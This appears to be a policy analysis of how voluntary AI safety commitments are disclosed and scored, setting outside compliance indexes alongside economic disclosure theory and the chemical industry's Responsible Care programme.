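The order of the dates is slightly odd, because a company can hire an auditor to assess whether its controls work a month before it has minimum standards for those controls. The board committee might meet on the day the standards take effect. Since the auditors have no deadline to finish, the committee could first review compliance without any audit findings. A company could therefore meet all five commitments on time before anyone had established whether its controls work.

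It is also unclear how similar the companies' standards will be. The White House statement, as CNA quotes it, refers to "minimum internal standards", which suggests that each company could set its own. If so, a company with low standards could comply more easily than one with high standards, and a published list of compliant companies would be misleading.

Neither the accord nor the December commitments require companies to publish the audits or the board committees' reviews. PYMNTS noted this about the audits when the companies signed the accord. In this respect the accord is weaker than the 2023 commitments, which had no auditors but included a promise to publish the results of adversarial testing. Companies that signed both could still publish those results under the 2023 promise, if they consider it still in force.

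The accord has no penalties for a company that misses a deadline or reports nothing. Aalok Mehta, a former policy lead at Google, argues in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission could treat a broken public promise as deception. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force and attended the December meeting. But he would first have to learn that a company had broken its promise, and the accord doesn't give him the audits.

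The force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell &amp; Moring. That would be around the beginning of February, just after the last deadline. The report could list which companies had met the deadlines, but nothing in the force's published task requires this. For now, the accord remains at level 0.

On 4 December 2026, King Charles launched a still looser text, the Dumfries House Principles on AI, which are not meant to prescribe regulation, IT-Online (2026) reports. Executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch, according to The National, and the principles include shared responsibility between developers and deployers for foreseeable harms.

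### How the five schemes compare

The levels below apply to companies that report as expected under each scheme. A company that publishes nothing is at level 0 under any scheme.

| Scheme | What a company accepts | Who receives its report | Format and deadline | If it reports nothing | Disclosure level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Eight promises on testing, security and openness | The public | Own format, for each significant new model in scope; no date | No penalty, and outsiders may not know that it owed a report | 2 |
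| Seoul commitments (2024) | A safety framework and openness about its use, with exceptions for sensitive information | The public; trusted actors such as home governments may get more | Own format; framework due by the February 2025 summit | No penalty, but outsiders can see that the framework is missing | 2 |
| Hiroshima framework (2025) | A questionnaire about the G7 code of conduct | The OECD, which publishes the answers | Common questions with free-text answers; first reports due April 2025 | No penalty; the website has no report from it | 2 |
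| EU code of practice (2025) | Detailed commitments linked to duties in the AI Act | The AI Office; the public gets summaries at most | Full reports around each model's release; incident reports within 2 to 15 days | The Commission can demand documents and impose fines under the Act | 2 for the public, with much more for the regulator |
| White House accord (2026) | Internal controls, an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee | The company's own board | No set format; deadlines on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, but none for finishing an audit | No penalty, and the public may not find out | 0 |

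## What outside scorers have found about AI companies' compliance

Most public knowledge of whether AI companies keep their promises comes from academics and non-profits, because so little is published under the codes about their signatories. These outsiders score companies mainly from the companies' own documents. The scores vary widely between companies and are low on average. But a low score often means only that a company has published little evidence, and it may still have kept its promises.

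### Scores for the 2023 White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues carried out the most detailed test of a single code. They scored the 16 companies that had accepted the eight White House promises. Apple was the last to accept them, in July 2024.

The researchers broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using wording from the commitments. The promise to protect unreleased model weights, for example, became three indicators worth one point each: keeping the weights in a secure environment, having a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff who need it.

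The researchers scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, making 480 judgements in total. Two researchers made each judgement separately and agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team discussed the rest. A company got a point only if its own public documents contained enough evidence, so press reports and leaks didn't count. The evidence stops at 31 December 2024, so the scores are almost two years old and don't cover any model released since.

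The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Average scores varied even more between the eight promises than between companies.

| Promise | Average score | Companies with no points |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 1 |
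| Report publicly on models | 64% | 0 |
| Research risks to society | 55% | 0 |
| Share information about risks | 53% | 0 |
| Test models through red-teaming | 35% | 6 |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Protect model weights | 17% | 11 |

The highest figure, for labelling audio and images, includes full marks for companies whose models don't produce them. Among the eight companies whose models do, the average was 84%. The lowest figure, for model weights, counts Palantir among the eleven companies with no points. In the study's detailed tables, Palantir instead gets full marks because it doesn't appear to develop frontier models, which raises the average to 23%.

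Because the promises were vague, the researchers also had to decide what counted as keeping them. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them because its documents didn't show that they covered misuse, risks to society and national security. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Other scorers could reasonably have decided either case differently, which would change that company's total by about three percentage points.

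Some companies had published their own accounts of how they met the commitments, and Wang and colleagues didn't always agree with these accounts. Meta counted publishing material about its models as sharing information with companies and governments, but the researchers gave credit under that commitment only for information that went beyond public disclosure. They praised a web page that matches Anthropic's commitments to its actions, though they note that this doesn't establish whether those actions are enough.

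### What a zero means

A company that scores zero may have done nothing, or it may have kept its promise without publishing any evidence. *Silent Updates* (2026), which scores what AI providers disclose, includes a similar warning that a low score is not evidence of misconduct. A zero is more worrying if companies that keep a promise usually publish evidence of it.

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, can show how much. For a company that scored zero, the probability that it kept its promise is:

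P(kept | zero) = P(zero | kept) × P(kept) ÷ [P(zero | kept) × P(kept) + P(zero | not kept) × P(not kept)]

Suppose 100 companies promise to run a programme to detect insider threats, and 60 of them do. Companies don't like to describe their security, so only 18 of the 60 publish any evidence. The 40 companies without a programme have nothing to publish. A scorer would give 82 zeros: 42 to companies that kept the promise and 40 to companies that broke it. The formula gives:

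0.7 × 0.6 ÷ (0.7 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4) = 0.42 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 51%

Before seeing the score, a reader would have estimated a 60% chance that a company had kept its promise. A score of zero lowers that estimate only to 51%.

Now suppose the same 100 companies promise to reward outsiders who report flaws, and again 60 keep the promise. Such a scheme works only if outsiders know about it, so 57 of the 60 publish the details. The scorer gives the other 43 companies a zero, including three that kept the promise. The chance that a company with a zero kept its promise is now 3 in 43, or about 7%.

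These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a way to read the real ones. The zeros that eight companies got for rewarding outsiders are probably a worse sign than the zeros that eleven got for protecting model weights. But a zero can also come from unclear documents. Salesforce has a reward scheme but got no points because it didn't specify that the scheme covered its AI systems.

The strongest evidence of broken promises concerns public reporting, because it is the only one of the eight promises that a company breaks by publishing nothing. All 16 companies described what their models can do, but only five published safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Five also published the results of adversarial testing: Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. A company that scored zero could not claim to have kept the promise in private, though it could argue that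 the promise didn't cover its model or that the researchers had missed a document.

Points can be misleading too, because the researchers could not check whether the companies' documents were true. The share of promises the companies kept could therefore be higher or lower than the 53% average.

### Why members of the Frontier Model Forum scored higher

The Forum's six members took the top six places, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Several things other than membership could explain this gap, so it doesn't show that joining the Forum makes companies keep their promises.

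A small part of the gap comes from the scoring. Forum membership could earn a company two of the 30 points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a group that shares information about risks. Removing these two indicators for all 16 companies reduces the gap from 34 to 30 percentage points.

Selection could explain much of the rest, because the Forum's entry rules favour companies that already do safety work. Members also have more reason to keep these promises, which are about building powerful models. Palantir and Scale AI signed the same text, but building such models is not their main business.

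Large companies can afford more testing and more staff to write about it. But size can't be the whole explanation, since Apple and Nvidia are also very large and scored 13% and 50%.

Members might also publish more than other companies without doing more. A study that relies on public documents would still give them higher scores.

Finally, membership might have a real effect. The Forum's technical reports may help members put their safety frameworks into practice, and companies may try harder when they work alongside competitors. The study can't separate this effect from the others because it scored every company only once. Membership is also hard to separate from early signing, because all six members were among the first seven companies to accept the commitments. The seventh, Inflection, never joined the Forum and scored 37%, but one company is too little evidence to distinguish the two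 effects.

Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, so researchers could score their documents from before and after that date and compare any change with the change at similar companies outside the Forum. This would be a better test of the effect of membership, although two companies are a very small sample.

### Newer indexes of transparency and safety

Neither of the main newer indexes repeats the test of the White House promises, but both help with interpreting its results.

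*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about building, testing and distributing their main models. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The index measures openness rather than compliance with any code, so a company can score badly without having broken a promise.

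The five Forum members in the transparency index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle, in a group of seven companies that averaged 36. IBM scored far higher, though it had scored only 53% on the White House commitments, so Forum members probably didn't do well on those commitments just because they are more open in general. About a third of the index's points are for information on how companies build their models, such as their training data and energy use, and the White House commitments don't require most of this. Wan and colleagues suggest that the five companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

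The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, but the drop is hard to interpret. The researchers changed the criteria between the two editions, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). They also added companies that scored badly, such as xAI. However, most of the companies that appeared in both editions also lost points; Meta lost 29 and Mistral lost 37. Companies that wrote their own reports for the index scored considerably higher than those for which the researchers had to collect the information.

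The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and much broader. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then drew on 37 indicators to grade the companies from A to F in six areas. The indicators include safety tests, whistleblower protection, military use, plans for controlling future systems and participation in voluntary codes.

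Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The top four are the only Forum members among the nine. This pattern fits the earlier result, but it has the same possible explanations.

The grades are a poor guide to how well a company keeps its promises. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so a reader can't work out how much a broken promise lowered a company's grade. The evidence behind the grades is more useful. It shows, for example, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had submitted reports under the G7's Hiroshima framework, while Meta, xAI and Mistral had not.

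The Future of Life Institute also sent the companies a questionnaire, which can help show whether a rule that doesn't appear in a company's public documents is missing or merely unpublished. OpenAI's answers, for example, showed that it had no written rule requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident. But Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't return the questionnaire, and the institute can't independently verify the answers it did get.

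### Trackers of the Seoul commitments

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, graded the 16 original signatories of the Seoul commitments just after the February 2025 deadline for safety frameworks. It found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

Some companies published their frameworks late. An early version of METR's index shows only a draft from xAI and nothing from Nvidia, which signed late, but both later published full frameworks. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

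The number of companies that broke the promise depends on what counts as a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight, including all three Chinese signatories. METR counts six in its index because it treats IBM and Samsung as partial cases. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from Mistral or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), 16 months after the deadline.

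A company can publish a safety framework that commits it to little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the twelve published frameworks with risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would have scored 54%, which suggests that much better frameworks were already possible. The researchers also found many commitments too vague for anyone to check whether a company had kept them.

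Companies can also change their promises. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments across successive versions of the companies' frameworks. It compared each change with the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, to see whether that account disclosed the change.

Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. In their accounts of the changes, the companies failed to identify 64% of those that mattered, or 30% if a vague mention of the relevant group of commitments counts. They did not clearly announce 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. Anthropic has done better since version 2.2 of its policy by publishing a marked-up copy that shows every change.

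An AI system from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding for these figures. Zhu reviewed about a third of the results individually and checked a small sample of the rest, but no other person coded the changes independently. A different reader might disagree about which changes mattered.

Revisions are a serious problem for anyone who scores compliance. If a company promises to pause development when a model reaches a dangerous threshold, then removes the promise before the model gets there, a scorer who reads only the latest version will find no broken promise. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. Some had made a pause depend on what their competitors do. The Seoul commitments permit changes that a company publishes and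 explains, so these revisions may weaken the code without breaking it.

### Who revealed the shortfalls

Outsiders found most of the shortfalls above, and there is little sign of industry bodies doing the same. For example, METR, The Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute all reported that Mistral had no framework. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral responded to its failing grade by arguing that the index penalises companies that release their models openly. It said that its customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that openly available models are a check on the power of a few large companies.

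This may be a fair criticism of the grade, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised. Other developers of open models, including Meta, have published theirs. Axios quotes no industry body on the matter. Mistral isn't a member of the Frontier Model Forum, so the Forum had no particular duty to comment.

Amazon, a Forum member, had a narrower shortfall. Wang and colleagues found that the technical report for its Nova models described red-teaming by staff and outsiders but left out the results, which the 2023 commitments call for. Amazon had published its own account of its progress on the commitments. The researchers scored documents and did not ask companies for explanations, so Amazon's reasons for the omission are unknown. The Forum's annual report did not mention the omission.

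Journalists have found things that companies had not published. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI published its full whistleblowing policy only after press reports revealed very restrictive clauses that limited criticism of the company. This wasn't a breach of the White House or Seoul commitments, which don't include a promise about whistleblowing. But a scorer who used only companies' own documents would have had to ignore the press reports, which contained the most important evidence.

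Some of the most serious information has come from the companies themselves, including several developers' disclosures of testing incidents in 2026. No one could have discovered these incidents by reading safety frameworks and model reports. The disclosures also make it risky to compare companies by their number of known incidents, because a company that looks for problems and reports them could appear more dangerous than one that does neither.

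## Why an association publishes or withholds a member's shortfall

An industry body has strong reasons to keep quiet about a member's shortfall, because its members fund it, share a reputation and can leave. But its better members may want outsiders to know who fell short, and protecting bad performers may bring on the regulation that members hoped to avoid. Economists have studied both sides of this choice, starting with an argument that companies should voluntarily publish nearly all their results, even mediocre ones.

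### Why silence should look like bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller whose boxes can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie about the number but can leave a box unlabelled. A buyer should assume that an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with even three apples in the box would gain by labelling it "at least three". *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but can't misreport them. The buyer assumes the worst about anything missing, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything that matters.

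Suppose four companies, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Damson, score 90, 70, 40 and 10 on the same safety test. Outsiders know the scores but not which company got which.

1. If no company publishes, outsiders value each one at the average, 52.5. Alder and Birch are better than that, so both publish.
2. Outsiders now know that the silent companies scored 40 and 10, an average of 25. Cedar would rather have people know about its 40, so it publishes too.
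3. Only Damson is left, and outsiders can work out that it scored 10. It gains nothing by staying silent.

Every company except the worst discloses, and the worst company's silence gives away its score.

This works only if publishing is free, outsiders know that each company has a score to publish, and the statements are true and precise enough to check. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best in the world. A promise of "robust" controls is closer to the doctor's claim.

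Readers also need time to take in what companies publish. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only a few facts, and the salesman presents the most favourable ones. A sensible buyer then assumes that the missing facts are no better than the worst one presented. The same assumption is also reasonable for a collection of "typical practices" like the one that Chinese companies disclosed in 2025.

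Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that even a small cost of publishing keeps some companies silent. Suppose a company's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and publishing costs c. If companies below some threshold T stay silent, outsiders value a silent company at T/2. A company at the threshold gets the same value whether it publishes or not, so T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c. A cost of 0.1 would therefore keep every company below 0.2 silent, and a cost of 0.5 or more would keep them all silent. For an AI developer, the cost might come from revealing a detail that helps attackers or competitors.

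### Nothing to show or something to hide

Companies can also withhold information whose release wouldn't reduce their earnings. One reason, given by Dye (1985) in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, is that outsiders may not know whether managers have any information. A company with a bad result can then pass for one that has no result.

Let q be the probability that a company holds evidence of its quality that it can show to others. A company without evidence can't prove that it has none. Quality is again equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and companies with evidence publish it if their quality is above a threshold t. Two groups stay silent:

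- companies without evidence, which are a share 1 − q of all companies and have an average quality of 1/2
- companies hiding evidence of quality below t, which are a share qt and have an average quality of t/2.

Outsiders can't distinguish the two groups, so they value every silent company at the combined average:

[(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + qt]

A company with quality exactly t gains nothing by switching between publishing and silence, so this average must equal t. Multiplying both sides by the denominator and rearranging gives:

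qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0

The positive solution is:

t = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) ÷ q

If q = 0.75, then t = (0.5 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 1/3. Out of 100 companies, 75 have evidence of their quality and 25 have none. The 50 companies with evidence of quality above 1/3 publish it, and the other 25 with evidence withhold it. The silent companies are therefore the 25 with no evidence, whose average quality is 1/2, and the 25 withholding evidence, whose average is 1/6. Outsiders value them all at 1/3, which is too high for the companies withholding evidence and, on average, too low for those with none.

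The same formula shows what happens as more companies hold evidence.

| Probability that a company holds evidence (q) | Threshold (t) | Companies in 100 that publish | Companies that hide a result | Companies with nothing to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 29 | 21 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.96 | 0.17 | 80 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90 | 9 | 1 |

A duty to measure raises q. If every member of a code has to run a test, and outsiders know that all of them ran it, outsiders can conclude that a member that publishes nothing is withholding its result. As q rises, more companies publish voluntarily, because fewer companies are silent for lack of a result and outsiders have more reason to suspect the silent ones. The number that hide a result can rise at first, as it does between q = 0.5 and q = 0.75, because more companies have results. Without a duty to measure, a company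 that expects a bad result also has a reason not to run the test.

A formal duty to report may not stop a company from staying silent. Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, assumes that companies weigh the costs and benefits of complying, even when they face penalties if caught. A voluntary code that requires reports but has no penalty may therefore do little to make a company disclose what it wants to hide.

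### Why one member's failure is everyone's problem

Outsiders judge a company partly by its industry, but these models count only the company's own results toward its reputation. Tirole, in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, explains that when an individual's record is hard to see clearly, people also rely on the group's past behavior. A new member can therefore suffer for what happened before it joined.

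King, Lenox and Barnett applied this idea to companies in 2002. They called an industry's shared reputation a "reputation commons", which any one company can damage for all the others, just as one user can damage a shared fishery. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, give the example of contaminated spinach, which hurt sales of all salad products, including those from companies with no contamination. They also quote the founding chairman of the American nuclear operators' institute: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

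Shared reputation can lead even the highest-scoring company to oppose publication. Suppose an association holds the four test scores above, which average 52.5, and the public currently guesses that each company scores 60. The table shows what the public would think of each company after publication, depending on how much people judge a company by its group.

| Company | Score | Public's view if half of it depends on the group average | Public's view if 80% of it depends on the group average |
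|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 90 | 71 | 60 |
| Birch | 70 | 61 | 56 |
| Cedar | 40 | 46 | 50 |
| Damson | 10 | 31 | 44 |

In the first case, Alder gains from publication and Birch gains slightly. In the second, Alder gains nothing and the other three lose, so none of the four has a reason to vote for publication.

This result depends on the public overestimating the group. If people had guessed 45 for each company, every company except Damson would gain from publication even in the second case. An association therefore has most reason to hide its members' results when they are worse than people think. If outsiders can rule out other explanations, such as legal risk, they could reasonably treat its silence as bad news about the whole group.

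Shared reputation can also be a reason to publish early. Barnett and King argue that if people already understand how likely a company is to have an accident, they learn less from the accident, and it may do less harm to other companies. An association that had already named Damson as its weakest member could more easily convince the public that a failure at Damson was not typical, whereas if it had kept Damson's record secret, people might suspect it of hiding other problems.

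### Codes as clubs

*Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) compares voluntary environmental programmes to clubs. Members can use the programme's brand to tell customers, investors and regulators that they behave better than other companies. Outsiders can't use the brand, and one member's use doesn't leave less of it for the rest. Members usually spend far more on meeting the programme's requirements than on any fee.

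A member that uses the association's brand without doing the work the code requires is shirking. Potoski and Prakash list three "swords" to prevent this: outside audits, disclosure and punishment. They also point out that a company may fall short because it lacks the staff or knowledge to comply. A small developer in that position may need help more than punishment, though customers would still want to know about the shortfall.

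Strict rules make a club's brand more informative but discourage companies from joining. A larger membership makes the brand better known, but if every company joins, membership no longer identifies the best ones. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash see every club as facing a tension between attracting members and upholding standards. Naming members that fall short makes this tension worse, because a company unsure of meeting the standard would risk less by staying out.

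An association that doesn't monitor its members or enforce its code can suffer from **adverse selection**, because the companies that most want its badge are those with the most to hide. Suppose Alder, Birch, Cedar and Damson would score 90, 70, 40 and 10. A new badge is free, and the public assumes that any company with the badge would score 60. Alder and Birch don't need it because they can already prove their higher scores, but Cedar and Damson both gain by taking it. Once the public realises that badge holders average only 25, Cedar does better by dropping the badge and publishing its score, which leaves Damson as the only badge holder.

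Barnett and King list what a badge needs to avoid this. Joining must be worthwhile for good companies but too burdensome for weak ones. Somebody credible, usually an outside auditor, must check that members comply. Outsiders must also be able to reward or punish individual companies, for instance by choosing whose products to buy.

An association that depends on members' fees may not want to meet these conditions. If the Frontier Model Forum's six members contributed equally to its 2025 revenue, losing one would cost it about half a million dollars. The association would also lose that company's safety research and warnings about shared threats, which might leave the other members worse off. Damson could threaten to leave unless the association kept quiet about its shortfall, and the threat would be stronger if Damson were one of the largest members.

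Alder has the opposite interest, because it spends money to meet the standard while Damson gets the same badge for less. Alder could also threaten to leave, or it could publish its own results and challenge the other members to do the same. Yue and Ingram argue in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem* that an industry can protect its reputation if it has effective punishments and can exclude companies. They base this on the history of a New York bankers' association. These measures work only if an association is willing to lose Damson's fees.

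### The threat of regulation

Companies may also adopt a code to prevent a law. In the model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), companies voluntarily do just enough that campaigners no longer think it worth pressing for legislation.

As a simplified example, suppose a safety law would be worth 100 to campaigners and a successful campaign would cost them 60. They would gain 40 by campaigning. But if the companies voluntarily provided measures worth 40, the law would add only 60, and campaigning would gain them nothing. The companies would have avoided the most expensive part of the law. If a scandal cut the cost of campaigning to 20, the companies would have to provide measures worth 80 to prevent the law.

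The example also shows why companies that form an association to prevent legislation might hide shortfalls. If their code appears to provide 40 but really provides 10, publishing evidence of broken promises would show campaigners that a law was worth fighting for after all.

However, legislators don't have to trust a code that publishes nothing. If they treat missing results as bad results, as Grossman's buyers do, companies can prevent a law only by proving that the code works. The threat of regulation can then give an association a reason to check its members and name those that fall short. Andrew King argues in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on this threat, or on pressure from campaign groups, to discipline members, and that they also need clear and impartial evaluation.

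AI developers face a stronger threat in Europe, where the AI Act already provides for fines, than in the United States. The White House has asked for an industry agreement, which gives American developers a reason to agree on something but little reason to publish shortfalls.

### Antitrust, defamation and broken promises

Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that harm competition. Barnett and King note that it often prevents industry bodies from controlling and punishing their members. AI developers now have an antitrust case of their own to worry about.

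On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. The alleged agreement largely dates from 12 September, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together and the heads of the other three companies publicly agreed.

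ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to competitors restraining themselves together. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own for safety reasons, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Publishing whether Damson tested its models wouldn't restrain anyone, so the lawsuit is a weak reason to hide Damson's record. It is a better reason to avoid a joint punishment, such as an agreement among the other members to stop doing business with Damson. An association could publish the facts and let each customer decide how to respond.

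Private discussions may be riskier than publication because competitors can use them to coordinate without their customers knowing. Amodei suggested in his essay that the government issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption or legislation to start work.

Legal caution hasn't stopped the companies from sharing information when they have a common opponent. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Frontier Model Forum to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to copy their models. But that information was about outsiders' conduct, and a member has much more reason to resist sharing information about its own.

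A company could also sue an association for defamation if it wrongly accused the company of breaking a promise, and even a successful defence might be expensive for a body as small as the Forum. The risk is lower for a statement of fact, such as "Damson tested three of its six models", than for a judgement that Damson is careless. An association could reduce the risk further by giving members time to correct errors and requiring them to agree to publication when they join.

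Precise promises create a different problem, because people can prove that a company broke them. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accused of Misleading Users Over Soaring AI Costs in New Lawsuit* describes a class action accusing Anthropic of misleading customers about two plans that were supposed to provide five or twenty times the usage of a cheaper one. The case is about pricing, but a lawyer could bring a similar claim over a promise such as "we test every model before release." A published list of shortfalls would give plaintiffs evidence that they might otherwise have to obtain through a court.

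A company can limit this risk by making vaguer promises or withdrawing precise ones. Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic stopped committing to unilaterally delay certain potentially dangerous development in some circumstances. No evidence shows that it did so to avoid lawsuits, and competition is a more obvious explanation. But the change illustrates an awkward position for AI developers, because the only restraint the plaintiffs in the antitrust case accept is slowing down while competitors continue, which is the hardest kind for a company to promise.

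### How well the theory fits AI developers

A company's silence may suggest a problem, depending on what it has not disclosed. The table compares two facts about a promised safety test that outsiders might want to know.

| What the theory requires | Whether the company ran the test | What the test found |
|---|---|---|
| The company has the information | Yes | Only if it ran the test |
| Publishing costs little | Usually | Less often, since details may help attackers or competitors |
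| Outsiders can check the claim | Yes, if they can see dated records | Harder, since they must also judge the method |
| Outsiders care about the answer | Some do | Some do |

A company always knows whether it ran a test, so ignorance can't plausibly explain its silence on that point. Smith argues similarly in the lecture that when managers clearly have information but withhold it, the disadvantages of publishing are a more likely explanation than ignorance. Saying that a test took place usually has few disadvantages, so if an AI developer stays silent when other companies have published their records, outsiders should suspect that it didn't run the test.

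Security is a partial exception, because a company may not be able to prove that it protects its model weights without describing its defences. Grossman suggests that sellers who can't prove their quality can offer a warranty instead, such as a promise to pay if a car breaks down. Warranties would work poorly for the worst risks from AI, because years could pass before a failure and the damage could exceed what the company could pay.

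The weakest assumption may be that outsiders react when a developer withholds its results. Many customers choose a model for its abilities and price, and may never look for its developer's safety record. Potoski and Prakash warn that companies can meet all of a programme's requirements without getting any reward from the public. Alder would then gain little by publishing its 90, and the chain of disclosures would never start. Large buyers, insurers and governments could start it by asking every developer for the same record and treating a refusal as a bad result.

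Competitors sometimes match each other's promises without any such pressure. In his reply to Amodei's essay, Altman praised Anthropic's commitment to giving independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, and said OpenAI would do the same. Grossman's argument predicts this kind of response, although it was a promise and not yet a disclosure. The antitrust plaintiffs cite this exchange, among other public ones, as evidence of an illegal agreement.

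The public has trouble distinguishing chemical companies, but there are few frontier AI developers, and many people can tell OpenAI from Google. A minor failure at one may therefore do little harm to the other's reputation with customers. After a disaster at either, however, legislators would probably write one law for all frontier developers. The companies share the risk of regulation more than the risk of losing customers, so each has a reason to worry about dangerous failures at the others.

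With so few members, an association can also see quickly who is falling short. But it has more to lose by saying so publicly, because if even one member left, the code could lose one of the world's most capable developers. That company could keep selling its models and point to its own safety framework instead.

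## Chemical and nuclear industry programmes that kept members' results private

American chemical makers and nuclear utilities each set up a safety programme after a disaster damaged their whole industry, and both programmes kept individual members' results from the public. Members of the chemical programme cut pollution no faster than other companies, although joining may have reduced their accidents. The nuclear programme has a much better reputation, but the evidence about its effects is weaker. Fellow members and an insurer could see its results, as could the regulator when a plant had serious problems.

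### Responsible Care and what the public saw

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The next year, Canadian chemical companies launched a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied other dangerous industries for lessons after the 2010 spill. The industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted the programme in 1989.

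King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls also showed that people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

The association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, on matters such as emergency planning, waste and how customers handle chemicals, but did not specify the results companies had to achieve. For example, a company could arguably comply with the pollution code by using less office paper, because the code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount.

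Each year, members assessed their own progress and submitted the findings, signed by their chief executives. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In *Industry Codes of Practice*, Nash writes that some companies reportedly resigned under pressure to improve, and traces how more people gradually gained access to members' results.

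| Year | What the association did | Who could see how a member was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Began the programme | A consultant, who combined all the members' results |
| 1996 | Named slow members to a committee of its board | The committee |
| 1998 | Told each member to set at least one performance goal and report on it publicly | The public, but only on a goal the member had chosen |
| 2000 | Decided to rank members from 1 to 191 on parts of the codes | Every other member |

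For most of the 1990s, the public could see only a list of members and, at most, a combined result (level 1). The 1998 rule raised disclosure to level 2.

From 1994 a member could also ask for a visit from a team of industry managers and outsiders. The team checked whether the company had, for example, a written plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. The company owned the team's report and decided who could read it. About half the members had received a visit by July 2000.

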